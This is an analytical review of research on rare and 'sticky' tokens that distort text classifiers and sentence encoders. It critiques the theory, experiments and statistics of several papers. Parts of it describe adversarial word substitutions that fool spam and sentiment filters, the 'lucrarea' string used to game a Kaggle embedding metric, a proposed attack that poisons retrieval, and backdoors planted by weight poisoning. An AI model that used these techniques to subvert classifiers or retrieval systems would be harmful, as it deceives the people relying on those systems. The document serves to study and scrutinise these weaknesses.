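A classifier can also respond to a word because of a chance pattern in its labelled data. Even if "definitely" is equally common in positive and negative reviews in general, it may appear more often in the positive reviews in one dataset, just as ten coin tosses may give seven heads. With thousands of words in the vocabulary, some will appear noticeably more often in one class by chance.

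Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, turned this idea into a theory. Their model has two equally likely classes, 0 and 1, and draws the tokens of each text independently, ignoring word order. Informative tokens are more probable in one class. Uninformative tokens have the same probability in both, but their observed frequencies differ by chance. For each token, the classifier calculates

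δ = log(observed frequency in class 1) − log(observed frequency in class 0)

A token is spurious if it is uninformative but δ exceeds a threshold γ. With γ = 0.5, its observed frequency in class 1 must be more than 1.65 times that in class 0.

Proposition 1 estimates how many such tokens to expect. If there are V uninformative tokens, each with a probability of at most p, the expected number of spurious ones is at least

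V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

Here D is the size of the labelled data. The paper introduces D as the number of texts, but the proof uses it as the number of words. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x. The proof uses the fact that when counts are large, the logarithm of an observed frequency is roughly normally distributed around the logarithm of the true frequency. So for an uninformative token, δ is roughly normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of at least σ.

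Suppose the labelled data contain D = 1,000,000 tokens and there are 10,000 uninformative words, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. Then σ² is about 0.1 and σ about 0.316, so the threshold of 0.5 is 1.58 standard deviations above the mean. About 5.7% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so about 570 of the 10,000 words would be spurious. For words with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, σ is 0.032, so the threshold is almost 16 standard deviations above the mean and practically no word will pass it.

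The figure of 570 is a loose lower bound. With half the tokens in each class, the variances of the two estimates add up to 4(1/p − 1)/D, four times the σ² in the proposition. The last column of the table uses this full variance.

| Frequency of each word | Expected count per class | Spurious words, lower bound | Spurious words, full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0 | 62 |
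| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 570 | 2,150 |

These figures cover only words that lean toward class 1, and about as many lean toward class 0.

The normal approximation is less accurate when counts are as low as five per class, because it treats whole-number counts as continuous. Exact probabilities for such counts give about 2,380 spurious words instead of 2,150, if words that occur only in class 1 also count as spurious. At a word frequency of 1 in 1,000,000, the approximation fails. The proposition gives a lower bound of 3,085 spurious words, but the exact calculation gives about 2,660, partly because more than a third of the words never occur.

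For rare words, σ² is close to 1/(Dp), where Dp is the expected number of times the word occurs in the classifier's labelled data. A word expected ten times is at risk whether the dataset is large or small. Dp does not include occurrences in the encoder's training text. The word "refund", for example, is common in web text but may occur only a few times in a set of labelled film reviews.

Chance correlations of this kind are also hard to find by inspecting the data. *Competency Problems* (2021) describes a statistical test for single words that predict the label too well, with a strict correction for testing many words at once. The correction prevents chance findings, but it also keeps the test from flagging rare words. With two balanced classes, 10,000 words and an overall error rate of 1%, a word must occur at least 20 times, always in the same class, before a one-sided test of this kind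 can flag it. The test would miss a word that occurs five times, all in spam, although a classifier might still give it a large weight.

### From spurious words to a changed label

To explain how spurious tokens lead to wrong labels, Kuleshov and colleagues assume that inserting a spurious token into a text, or substituting it for another token, raises the score of class 1 by at least γ. They say this holds by construction for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each token. This is true for insertions, because a token's weight is its δ. But a replacement also removes the old token's δ, so the score can rise by less than γ if the old token also favored class 1.

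*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that if a neural network's training data contain rare spurious correlations, an attacker can lower the network's accuracy by adding the same pattern to a new input. The paper treats it as a hypothesis that these correlations cause some adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier), and it cites evidence that others have different causes.

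Proposition 2 concerns insertions. Take a text of L tokens in which at most a share r are informative, each adding at most η to the score of the true class. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the number of insertions needed to change the label is at most

rLη / (σ · Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V))), rounded up

The numerator is the most evidence the text can contain for its true class. The strongest spurious token exceeds the denominator with probability at least 1 − ρ. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

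Suppose a text of 100 tokens has 10 informative ones with η = 1, so the inserted tokens must overcome a total of 10. With the same 10,000 words at 1 in 100,000 and ρ = 0.05, the strongest spurious token adds at least 1.09, and ten insertions are enough. A vocabulary ten times as large would reduce the number of insertions only to eight.

The proof has a gap because it assumes that each of the strongest T tokens exceeds the value derived for the single strongest one. An attacker could avoid this problem by inserting the strongest token T times, but only if the classifier counts repetitions. The Naive Bayes model in the paper's experiments records only whether a word is present.

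### What the experiments show

No experiment in the paper inserts tokens. Kuleshov and colleagues replaced words, so their result about insertions is purely theoretical.

The search program started with a correctly labelled text and considered up to 20 near-synonyms for each word, all with the same part of speech. It made the replacement that most raised the classifier's score for the wrong label, and repeated this until the classifier was 90% confident in that label or half the words were different. On average, it replaced about 10% of the words. For reviews and news, the edited text also had to remain about as probable as the original under a simple language model.

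The tasks were to detect spam (about 75,000 emails), distinguish positive from negative Yelp reviews (almost 600,000) and detect fake news (about 6,300 articles). Besides Naive Bayes, the researchers tested an LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence) and two convolutional networks, one that reads words and one that reads characters. As a control, they made random changes to the texts. The table shows the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly.

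| Task | Text | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word network | Character network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Original | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.7 | – |
| Spam | Random changes | 97.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | – |
| Spam | Chosen replacements | 15.1 | 39.8 | 64.5 | – |
| Yelp | Original | 88.0 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| Yelp | Random changes | 86.8 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 93.1 |
| Yelp | Chosen replacements | 44.5 | 33.2 | 34.5 | 49.8 |
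| News | Original | 90.7 | 93.1 | 96.0 | 93.4 |
| News | Random changes | 84.0 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| News | Chosen replacements | 51.0 | 30.0 | 79.6 | 11.0 |

Random changes had little effect, causing a drop of at most 6.7 points, so the damage came from the choice of words. An experiment on rare tokens needs a similar control, because any edit could reduce accuracy somewhat.

Human raters disagreed on whether the edits preserved the meaning. Five people labelled each of 100 original texts per task and their edited versions. From the original to the edited texts, their accuracy rose from 87% to 93% on spam but fell from 93% to 87% on Yelp and from 64% to 58% on news. The edited texts got similar marks to the originals for writing quality. But when raters compared 500 Yelp reviews with their edited versions on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (identical), they gave only 57% of the pairs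 a 4 or a 5. For news, they gave 51% a 4 or a 5.

Some of the edits plainly changed the meaning, so it was correct for the classifier's score to change. In one review of a Thai restaurant, the program replaced "worst" with "largest", and the classifier's confidence that the review was negative fell from 99% to 0%.

The experiments also don't test whether accidental correlations caused the errors, because Kuleshov and colleagues never counted the spurious words in their datasets or checked whether the search had chosen them. They acknowledge that a replacement can work because the new word appears more often in one class by chance, has a second meaning, or really is more common in that class.

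In the paper's Yelp experiment, texts edited to fool Naive Bayes also lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 94.7% to 80.8%. This could be because both models learned the same accidental patterns from the same reviews, or because the edits changed the meaning of the texts.

The other result counts against accidental correlation as the main explanation. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognise mouse genes, using 100,000 DNA sequences of up to 400 letters. Naive Bayes had only 256 features, one for each sequence of four letters, so a typical feature would have occurred many thousands of times. By Proposition 1, almost none of them should lean to one class by chance. Yet replacing about 5% of the letters lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 8.7%. Such attacks evidently don't need accidental correlations, and the attacks on text may not either.

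*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a later attack that prefers replacement words weakly correlated with the original class or strongly correlated with another. In the paper's worked example, an older method that chose synonyms by meaning alone needed two replacements to change the label. This fits the theory, but the correlations the attack uses need not be accidental.

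### Tokens the classifier never saw

If a token is absent from the classifier's labelled data, it can't be accidentally correlated with either class. Naive Bayes would practically ignore it. Naive Bayes programs usually add a small constant to every count to avoid zeros, so with classes of equal size, an unseen token gets the same probability in both and doesn't change the score.

An embedding-based classifier can't ignore a token absent from its training data so easily, because the encoder has a vector for every item in its vocabulary. That vector's position in embedding space can change the score, whether or not the encoder was trained on the token. If it was, the change may be reasonable. For example, a complaints classifier whose training data lacked the word "outraged" should still respond to it, because its vector resembles those of similar words. A barely trained token's vector may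 not resemble those of similar words, so its effect on the score may not be reasonable.

A linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder has no weights for individual tokens, so the estimate of 570 spurious words doesn't apply to it. Chance can still affect its weight vector w, which depends on whole training texts. If the few complaints in a small training set happen to be about deliveries to the same city, w may point partly in a direction associated with that city. A token that never occurred in those texts could then raise the complaint score because inserting it shifts the text's embedding partly in that direction.

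The way logistic regression learns also limits the effect. With the usual penalty on long weight vectors, w is a weighted sum of the training texts' embeddings. If an odd token moves z at right angles to all of those embeddings, the linear score doesn't change. This could plausibly happen with 16 training texts and 768 dimensions, because at least 752 independent directions are at right angles to every training embedding. With thousands of texts, w can have a component in almost any direction.

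A token that is rare in both the encoder's training text and the labelled data can change the score through both its position in embedding space and an accidental correlation with a class. One way to separate the two effects is to keep the encoder fixed, retrain the classifier on fresh samples of labelled texts and insert the same token each time. The token would shift z identically in every run. If the change in score kept its sign and size, the token's position relative to a stable class boundary would explain it. If the sign varied from sample to sample, the cause would be accidental correlations in the labelled data.

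## Tokens that distort whole-sentence embeddings

The most direct evidence that one token can disturb the embedding of a whole text began with "LLM Prompt Recovery", a 2024 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Google's Gemma model had rewritten a set of texts, and competitors had to guess the instruction behind each rewrite. Kaggle scored each guess by embedding it and the true instruction with the base version of Sentence-T5, a text encoder, and cubing the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

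### How "lucrarea" raised competition scores

Yüksel's *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces* is a competitor's first-hand account. It gives the scores for several guesses when the true instruction was "Convert this text into a sea shanty". The scores are cubed, so the last column shows their cube roots.

| Guess | Score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Transform this text into a sea shanty. | 0.971 | 0.990 |
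| Convert this text into a song. | 0.638 | 0.861 |
| Make this text better. | 0.621 | 0.853 |
| Convert this text into rap format. | 0.593 | 0.840 |

The guess "Make this text better" scores almost as well as the one that mentions a song, because vague instructions lie near the middle of the embedding space and so are fairly similar to everything. Competitors soon exploited this. *Solution Summary*, another competitor's account, reports a score of 0.63 for submitting the same vague sentence for every text.

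Yüksel then looked for answers that were not English but would score even higher. A program filled ten positions from left to right. At each position, it tried every ordinary token and kept the one with the highest average score against a pool of instructions. After a second pass, it produced "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", which scored higher on average than any natural-language instruction. Yüksel finished 11th using these findings and a model trained to guess the instructions.

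The winning team used the same Romanian word. According to a competitor's slides, *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* (payanotty, 2024), the team appended a string ending in many copies of "lucrarea" to its guesses and claimed that this raised the score by up to 0.05. A gain of 0.05 on a guess that scored 0.65 would raise its cosine similarity from 0.866 to 0.888. The gain mattered for the ranking, since *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports a team score of 0.657, only 0.059 below the winner's.

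payanotty also explains why the team chose this word. Adding several copies of Sentence-T5's end-of-text marker to an answer raises its similarity to other texts. The scoring program ran a version of the encoder that did not recognise the marker as a special token, so the team searched exhaustively for strings with a similar embedding. If this second-hand account is right, "lucrarea" worked because it resembled one of the most common symbols in the encoder's input.

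*Prompt Recovery Challenge* describes a team that scored highly without using odd tokens. The team came 13th out of 2,175 with one optimised string, built only from common whole words, that it used for every answer.

### The definition of a sticky token

To test the effect outside the competition, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, chose pairs whose similarities were spaced 0.02 apart, and repeatedly added a token to one sentence of each pair. With Sentence-T5, adding "and" changed the similarities only a little, while adding "lucrarea" moved them toward about 0.8.

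That value matches u, the mean cosine similarity between the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers computed u by passing each token through the whole encoder as a separate text, so u describes the encoder's outputs, not the rows of its embedding matrix.

A token t is sticky for an encoder if, for all sentences s₁ and s₂,

|Sim(s₁, s₂ with n copies of t) − u| ≤ ε

whether the copies go at the start, at the end or in random positions. Sim is cosine similarity, and ε is a tolerance that differs between encoders. For Sentence-T5 base, ε is 0.11, so the similarity must end up between about 0.69 and 0.91.

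Taken literally, the definition is extremely demanding for some encoders, because it allows the two sentences to be identical, with a similarity of 1 before the insertion. In all-mpnet-base-v2, u is 0.19 and ε is 0.07, so adding the token to one of these sentences would have to cut the similarity to 0.26 or less. Eight copies of the token might do that if the sentence is short, but probably not if it is long.

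The competition result also poorly fits the idea of a pull toward the mean. A guess with a score of 0.65 already has a similarity of 0.87, which is above 0.8, and the winning string raised the similarity further, to 0.89. That value is still inside the permitted band, so it satisfies the inequality without moving toward u.

### Four steps of detection

Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so Chen and colleagues narrow the search in four steps.

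1. They take sentence pairs from ten English datasets of human similarity ratings and keep only the pairs whose similarity is below u.
2. They remove unreachable tokens and partial UTF-8 sequences, but keep special symbols.
3. They insert eight copies of each remaining token into five sampled pairs, score the changes and shortlist the top 2% of tokens.
4. They test each shortlisted token on all the pairs from step 1, with all three kinds of insertion, and reject it as soon as one result lies more than ε from u.

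The score in step 3 is

(M⁺ + αF⁺) / (M⁻ + βF⁻ + Sim(s₁, t) + γ)

M⁺ is the sum of all increases in similarity and M⁻ is the sum of all decreases, while F⁺ and F⁻ are the shares of pairs whose similarity rose and fell. For example, if the similarities of five pairs changed by +0.10, +0.08, +0.06, +0.04 and −0.01, M⁺ would be 0.28, M⁻ 0.01, F⁺ 0.8 and F⁻ 0.2. The term Sim(s₁, t) lowers the score of tokens that are close in meaning to the other sentence, such as "boat" when that sentence is about ships. The constants α, β and γ are small.

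The procedure tests only half of the definition. Because every pair starts below u, it can show that a token makes dissimilar sentences look more alike, but not that it makes paraphrases look less alike. The only evidence that a token can lower similarity comes from plots for a few example tokens. Also, pairs that start between u − ε and u already satisfy the inequality before the token is inserted, so for them the test shows only that the token doesn't move the similarity out of that range.

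The vocabulary filter affects BERT-style encoders far more than the others. It keeps 32,097 of T5's 32,100 tokens but only 23,699 of BERT's 30,522. The 6,823 removed tokens are probably mostly pieces that only continue a word, such as "##ing", because BERT's tokeniser treats them differently when they stand alone. The study therefore provides little evidence about these pieces in BERT-style encoders.

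The tolerance ε also makes the counts hard to compare between encoders. Under the paper's rule, ε is the upper quartile of the shortlisted tokens' distances from u plus 1.5 times their interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values), so more scattered distances tend to give a larger ε. For six encoders, including all four in the GTR family, the published ε instead matches the standard deviation of the token similarities to four decimal places, which suggests a different rule. The values of ε range from 0.025 to 0.209.

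In a check on Sentence-T5 base, the researchers used ten insertions and ten sampled pairs as the reference. A setting with eight insertions and five pairs, which requires less computation, reached 92.1% accuracy against that reference, so some tokens gain or lose the label "sticky" when the settings change modestly.

### 868 tokens in 40 encoders

The search found 868 sticky tokens in 40 encoders from 14 model families, counting a token once for each encoder in which it is sticky. T5's end-of-text marker accounts for 12 of the 868.

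The number of distorting tokens per encoder ranges from 2 in SFR-Embedding-2_R to 103 in gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. These counts are 0.003% to 0.14% of each encoder's vocabulary, so the paper's stated maximum of 1% looks like an error.

A model's size doesn't predict how many of these distorting tokens it has. The four versions of Sentence-T5, from smallest to largest, have 21, 30, 34 and 22. Across the 11 T5-based encoders, the rank correlation between size and count is 0.127 (p = 0.706).

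Four encoders built on Mistral 7B have the same size and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but they have 2, 17, 31 and 46 sticky tokens. The encoder with 46 has the strictest tolerance of the four, so a loose tolerance can't explain its high count. All four started from the same kind of language model, so what that model failed to learn about its tokens can't by itself determine which ones become sticky, and the later training as an encoder must matter too.

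The base model still has some influence on which tokens are sticky. The token "lucrarea" is sticky in the base versions of Sentence-T5, GTR and Instructor, which all derive from T5. T5's placeholder token number 27 is sticky in eight of the 11 T5-based encoders.

### Many sticky tokens are ordinary words

About 7% of the sticky tokens (64) are special symbols, such as BERT's separator and mask tokens. About 22% (191) contain characters outside the English alphabet, including Cyrillic fragments, Chinese characters and mathematical signs. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that the encoders were trained on too little non-English text.

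The percentages can't support that conclusion without a base rate. The vocabulary of jina-embeddings-v3, for example, has 250,002 tokens for many languages, so a random sample would also contain many non-English tokens. The paper doesn't compare these percentages with those for the rest of each vocabulary, or check the sticky tokens against token counts in a corpus.

Most of the remaining 71% look unremarkable. They include "hello" in the largest Sentence-T5 model, "velvet" in the second largest, "human" and "carpet" in e5-base, and "village" and "nine" in GritLM-7B. Language models are unlikely to have had too few examples of "human" or "hello". Some of the non-English tokens are also common words, such as the French "sont" ("are") and the Russian "много" ("much") in e5-mistral-7b-instruct.

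Several special symbols are even better counterexamples. T5 learned by filling gaps in text, and its training program marked each gap with a numbered placeholder, starting at 0. Placeholder 0 must therefore be one of the most frequent tokens in that training, although Chen and colleagues describe T5's placeholders as unused. It is sticky in three encoders. The end-of-text marker is also very common, and it is sticky in every T5-based encoder.

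Stickiness is therefore not the same as under-training, though under-trained tokens might still be sticky more often than others. One could test this by ranking a vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's indicators and comparing how many tokens are sticky at each end of the ranking.

### Harm in search and clustering

Chen and colleagues measured the practical damage by inserting copies of distorting tokens at the start or end of texts from 16 benchmark tasks. The copies made up 10% of each text's length. As a control, they inserted the same number of tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary. The table shows some of the results, where higher scores are better.

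| Encoder | Task | Unchanged | Random tokens | Sticky tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base | Search, NFCorpus | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
| Sentence-T5 base | Search, SciFact | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Instructor base | Search, SciFact | 57.88 | 57.70 | 43.47 |
| UAE-Large | Search, NFCorpus | 37.61 | 37.70 | 37.79 |
| Instructor base | Clustering, Biorxiv | 26.40 | 18.05 | 26.05 |
| e5-base | Clustering, newsgroups | 43.75 | 22.15 | 20.00 |
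| UAE-Large | Clustering, newsgroups | 51.72 | 40.48 | 47.20 |

On NFCorpus, a collection of medical texts, random tokens hardly affected Sentence-T5's search quality, but sticky tokens more than halved it. The drops on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, were almost as large.

In clustering, random tokens inserted as a control often did at least as much harm as sticky ones. The random tokens halved e5-base's score on newsgroup posts. Almost any inserted token would cause this damage, so it can't be attributed to stickiness.

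The paper reports a significant difference between sticky and random tokens (p = 0.017, one-tailed), with a small to medium effect size (d = 0.41). The test covers 30 comparisons, from five encoders on six search and clustering tasks. Scores were lower with sticky tokens in 23 of the comparisons, and 2.23 points lower on average across all 30. But three comparisons account for 70% of the total difference: Sentence-T5 on both search tasks in the table and Instructor on SciFact. Without these three, the average difference falls to 0.74 points.

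The 30 comparisons are also not independent, since they reuse the same encoders and datasets. There is strong evidence of serious harm to search in some T5-based encoders, but the test supports at most a small average effect for encoders in general.

Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could add "lucrarea" to harmful documents so that a chatbot's search system retrieves them for harmless questions. A pull toward u would probably not be enough, because relevant documents usually have above-average similarity to the question and would still rank higher. The attacker would need a string that raises similarity above the average, as the competition winners' string did.

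### The classification results

Three of the 16 tasks test the claim about classifiers most closely. They involve sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, short messages by emotion, and voice assistant commands by intent. Their full results appear only in the paper's appendix. The table gives the average accuracy over the three, calculated from the published scores.

| Encoder | Parameters | Unchanged | Random tokens | Sticky tokens |
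|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base | 110 million | 65.9 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 137 million | 70.2 | 69.0 | 66.4 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 109 million | 70.4 | 67.4 | 67.3 |
| Instructor base | 110 million | 63.8 | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| e5-base | 109 million | 64.9 | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| SimCSE BERT base | 109 million | 62.8 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 109 million | 64.6 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
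| UAE-Large | 335 million | 71.9 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 7 billion | 66.1 | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 7 billion | 72.2 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| GritLM-7B | 7 billion | 56.5 | 51.3 | 46.9 |

For the eight smaller encoders, sticky tokens lowered accuracy by an average of 2.6 points, about the same as random tokens (2.7). Sentence-T5, whose search quality collapsed on NFCorpus, lost less than two points of accuracy. Only gte-base-en-v1.5 did clearly worse with sticky tokens, mainly on voice commands, where its accuracy fell from 77.7 to 74.9 with random tokens and to 70.4 with sticky ones.

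In the three large encoders, by contrast, sticky tokens did more harm than random ones in all nine comparisons, with an average loss of 6.2 points against 2.9. The biggest gap on emotions was in e5-mistral, whose accuracy fell from 48.4 to 46.9 with random tokens and to 40.2 with sticky ones. GritLM's figures deserve some caution because its baseline score on NFCorpus was only 7.0, compared with 33 and 40 for the other two, so something may have been wrong with its setup. Without GritLM, the average loss was still 2.8 points larger with sticky tokens than with random ones.

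These results conflict with the paper's suggestion that larger models are more robust. That suggestion is based mainly on UAE-Large, which is large only compared with the small encoders.

The classification test was much milder than the search that identified the sticky tokens. Under the 10% rule, a 12-token customer question would receive about one inserted token, whereas the search used eight. The paper doesn't specify whether the classifier's training texts also received tokens. If they did, the classifier could partly adapt to them.

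Accuracy can also hide changes in the output. If an insertion corrects five labels and makes five correct ones wrong, accuracy stays the same even though ten labels changed. The study did not publish label flips or classifier scores, so its small losses in accuracy don't rule out larger effects on individual texts.

### Attention to the inserted token

Chen and colleagues looked for a cause inside Sentence-T5 base. They added either a sticky token or a random one to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer), they recorded how much weight the other positions gave to the added token. In the middle layers, weights above 0.4 were more common for sticky tokens than for random ones.

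They then compared the two sets of weights in each layer using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution must shift to match the other. If every random token had a weight of 0.1 and every sticky token 0.4, the distance would be 0.3. The measured distance was moderate in layers 1 to 6, then grew and peaked in the final layers.

A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, as Kobayashi and colleagues showed for BERT's separator token. Sticky tokens include end-of-text markers, which may similarly receive large weights that have little effect. The analysis is also limited to one encoder and shows only a correlation.

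A more convincing test would block the other positions from attending to the inserted token but leave the token in the final average. If the similarities still moved toward u, the token's own hidden state would be responsible, and if they stopped moving, the other positions' attention to it would be.

### Why the similarity might settle near the mean

Chen and colleagues conjecture that anisotropy makes sticky tokens possible. Because embeddings occupy a narrow cone, a sticky token might pull any sentence toward one focal point, "potentially the origin", which would bring distant sentences closer together. The researchers say this conjecture needs rigorous validation. All 40 encoders were anisotropic, so they had no isotropic one for comparison.

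The origin is unlikely to be the focal point, because a vector that shrinks straight toward it keeps all its cosine similarities. Two other focal points are possible, and each leads to a different final similarity that can be calculated with simple geometry.

Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and an average similarity of u to each other. Their mean vector then has a length of about √u, which is also their average similarity to its direction. If a sticky token moved every text to the centre of the cone, similarities would be near √u.

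Alternatively, the inserted copies might outweigh the original text, so that the embedding becomes almost that of the token alone. The similarities would then settle at u, the average similarity between two unrelated embeddings, even without any special pull toward the mean.

| Encoder | u | √u | Permitted band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5 base | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.69 |
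| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

For Sentence-T5, the band is too wide to tell the two explanations apart. For the other two encoders, a token that moved texts to the centre would normally fail the test, so drowning out is the better explanation for their sticky tokens. This argument assumes that sentence embeddings are distributed like token embeddings, which may be only roughly true.

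It would also explain the competition. Kaggle's competitors wanted the highest possible average similarity, which is found at the centre of the cone. A string near the centre could raise similarities that were already above u. Comparing the embedding of a text plus eight copies with the embedding of the eight copies alone would directly test whether the copies drown out the text.

### A limit on the classifier's margin

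The definition of a sticky token has a consequence for classifiers that Chen and colleagues do not derive. Suppose a classifier compares each message with one example text per class, a and b. Its margin is the difference between the two similarities. If someone adds n copies of a sticky token and turns the message into s′, both similarities must lie between u − ε and u + ε. Therefore

|Sim(a, s′) − Sim(b, s′)| ≤ 2ε

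The message's margin can now be at most 2ε, however clearly the original belonged to one class. That limit is 0.05 for nomic-embed-text-v1.5, 0.17 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.22 for Sentence-T5 base. The last limit is probably too loose to matter much, since the similarities of the best and worst guesses in the sea-shanty example differ by only 0.15.

The bound also assumes that the full definition holds, but the detection procedure checked only pairs that started below u, and a message and an example of its own class will often start above it. A small margin can also keep its sign, which leaves the label unchanged, though a system that sends messages with a margin below 0.1 to a human would still handle the message differently.

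If the classifier compares messages with class averages instead of single examples, the bound no longer holds exactly. For embeddings of length 1, a message's similarity to a class average r is its mean similarity to the class examples divided by ‖r‖. When the examples are more varied, r is shorter because their embeddings cancel out more. If all similarities were u = 0.8, a message would score 0.84 for a uniform class whose average has length 0.95, and 0.89 for a varied class whose average has length 0.90. Sticky tokens would then push messages from both classes toward the class with the more varied examples, which an experiment could check.

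In logistic regression with the usual penalty, where w = Σ cᵢzᵢ combines the training embeddings, the weights cᵢ add up to zero if the penalty doesn't apply to the constant b. With embeddings of length 1, the score of the altered message is

s = b + Σ cᵢ Sim(zᵢ, s′)

If every similarity equalled u exactly, the weighted sum would be zero because the coefficients cᵢ sum to zero, and every message would receive the score b. If each similarity is within ε of u, the score can differ from b by at most ε Σ|cᵢ|. The sum Σ|cᵢ| can be large when the penalty is weak, so both labels may still be possible.

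## What happens when rare tokens are inserted into text classifiers

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) inserted strings such as "cf" and "tq" into negative film reviews. An ordinary sentiment classifier labelled only 4.2% of these reviews positive, but after the researchers tampered with its weights, it labelled all of them positive. The 4.2% figure suggests that rare strings do little harm to a normal classifier, though the test used only five strings, included no ordinary words for comparison, and each string may have appeared thousands of times in BERT's training data.

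### What "without changing the meaning" requires

An insertion leaves the meaning unchanged if a reader would take the added string for noise and the correct label stays the same. The string "tq" in a film review probably meets both conditions. Other strings are noise only in some contexts. For example, "mb" is noise in a film review but means megabytes in a complaint about a download limit. Kurita and colleagues assumed that their strings were neutral and did not ask readers whether they were.

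Misspellings keep the content of a message but can be evidence about its author. If spam contains more spelling errors than other email, a misspelling is a valid reason for a spam filter to raise its score. Misspelling a word can also produce common tokens along with rare ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of "asssembly", which a tokeniser may split into "ass" and the rare fragment "sembly". If a toxicity filter's score then rises, the common token "ass" is the likely cause.

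Foreign words aren't noise either: a program that routes customer messages could reasonably send one containing "lucrarea" to someone who reads Romanian.

A fair test needs people to label the original and altered texts without knowing which version they are reading, and others to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Raters in Kuleshov and colleagues' study often found that edits meant to be harmless had changed the meaning.

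The test also needs controls, in which researchers insert the same number of ordinary tokens at the same positions. They have to match the number of tokens rather than words, because a rare string that splits into three tokens takes up more of the text than a one-token word. They also need many control tokens, since ordinary words differ in how much they change the classifier's score.

Another approach is to change how the tokeniser splits the text without changing the text itself. For example, "Kentucky" could enter a model whole or as "K" and "entucky". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested this on text generators from the OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 families by splitting instructions into single characters. Models that had only been pretrained failed to write coherent answers, while versions trained further on example instructions and answers did much better. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*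 (2026) compares a language model's accuracy on normally and randomly split questions.

Neither paper isolates the effect of rare tokens. Researchers could do so by comparing a split that contains a leftover token with one that contains the same number of well-trained pieces. This would test the mechanism but not the practical risk, because people can't choose how the tokeniser splits the messages they type.

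### Why an embedding can't certify the meaning

Experimenters can check whether an edit preserved a text's meaning by comparing its embeddings before and after, which is cheaper than asking people. If the cosine similarity stays high, they accept that the meaning is unchanged. This reasoning is circular when the question is whether the inserted token distorts the embedding.

A similarity check can hide the effect under study. Suppose the encoder rescales embeddings to length 1 and the similarity between the old embedding z and the new one z′ is c. The distance between them is then √(2 − 2c), so the change in a linear score is limited:

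|Δs| = |w·(z′ − z)| ≤ ‖w‖ √(2 − 2c)

If w has length 5 and the experimenter keeps only edits with a similarity of at least 0.99, no score can change by more than 0.71. No token can then change the label of a text with a score of 1.5, because the filter has removed the insertions that would have moved the embedding further.

The check can also wrongly accept a sentence. With a sticky token added, similarities in Sentence-T5 base end up between about 0.69 and 0.91, so a check that accepts anything above 0.65 would accept even an unrelated sentence with the token added.

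A second encoder is a safer check only if the token doesn't distort that one too, and T5-based encoders share several sticky tokens. *CDAE* (2026) describes ideal embeddings as staying stable when a small edit preserves the meaning. That is a reasonable goal, but someone has to check independently that the edit does preserve the meaning. Two of the edits the paper lists, masking and dropping words, could remove the "not" from a review and reverse its meaning.

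### Rare strings in untampered classifiers

Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks, training all its weights further on labelled examples. They then inserted strings from a list of five ("cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb") into test texts. The target class for each task was positive sentiment, non-toxic or non-spam. The label flip rate is the share of texts from the other class that the model then assigns to the target class.

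| Task | Average length | Strings inserted | Flip rate | Performance on unchanged texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 11 words | 1 | 4.2% | 92.9 (accuracy) |
| Toxicity | 32 words | 3 | 7.3% | 80.2 (F1) |
| Spam | 328 words | 30 | 0.4% | 99.0 (F1) |

F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a single score, where 100 is the best possible. In all three tasks, the inserted strings made up about 8% of the average text.

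The flip rate also counts texts that the model would have misclassified without the inserted strings. The sentiment classifier got 7.1% of unchanged reviews wrong, so a flip rate of 4.2% is not evidence that the strings changed any predictions.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) also supports this reading. It used similar strings and the same film reviews, but with negative sentiment as the target, and its clean model had a flip rate of 8.9%. If the strings had no effect and both classes were equally common, the flip rates in the two directions would average to the ordinary error rate. They average 6.6%, and the two models' error rates were 7.1% and 7.5%. The comparison is rough because the models were trained separately, but it suggests that the strings had little effect.

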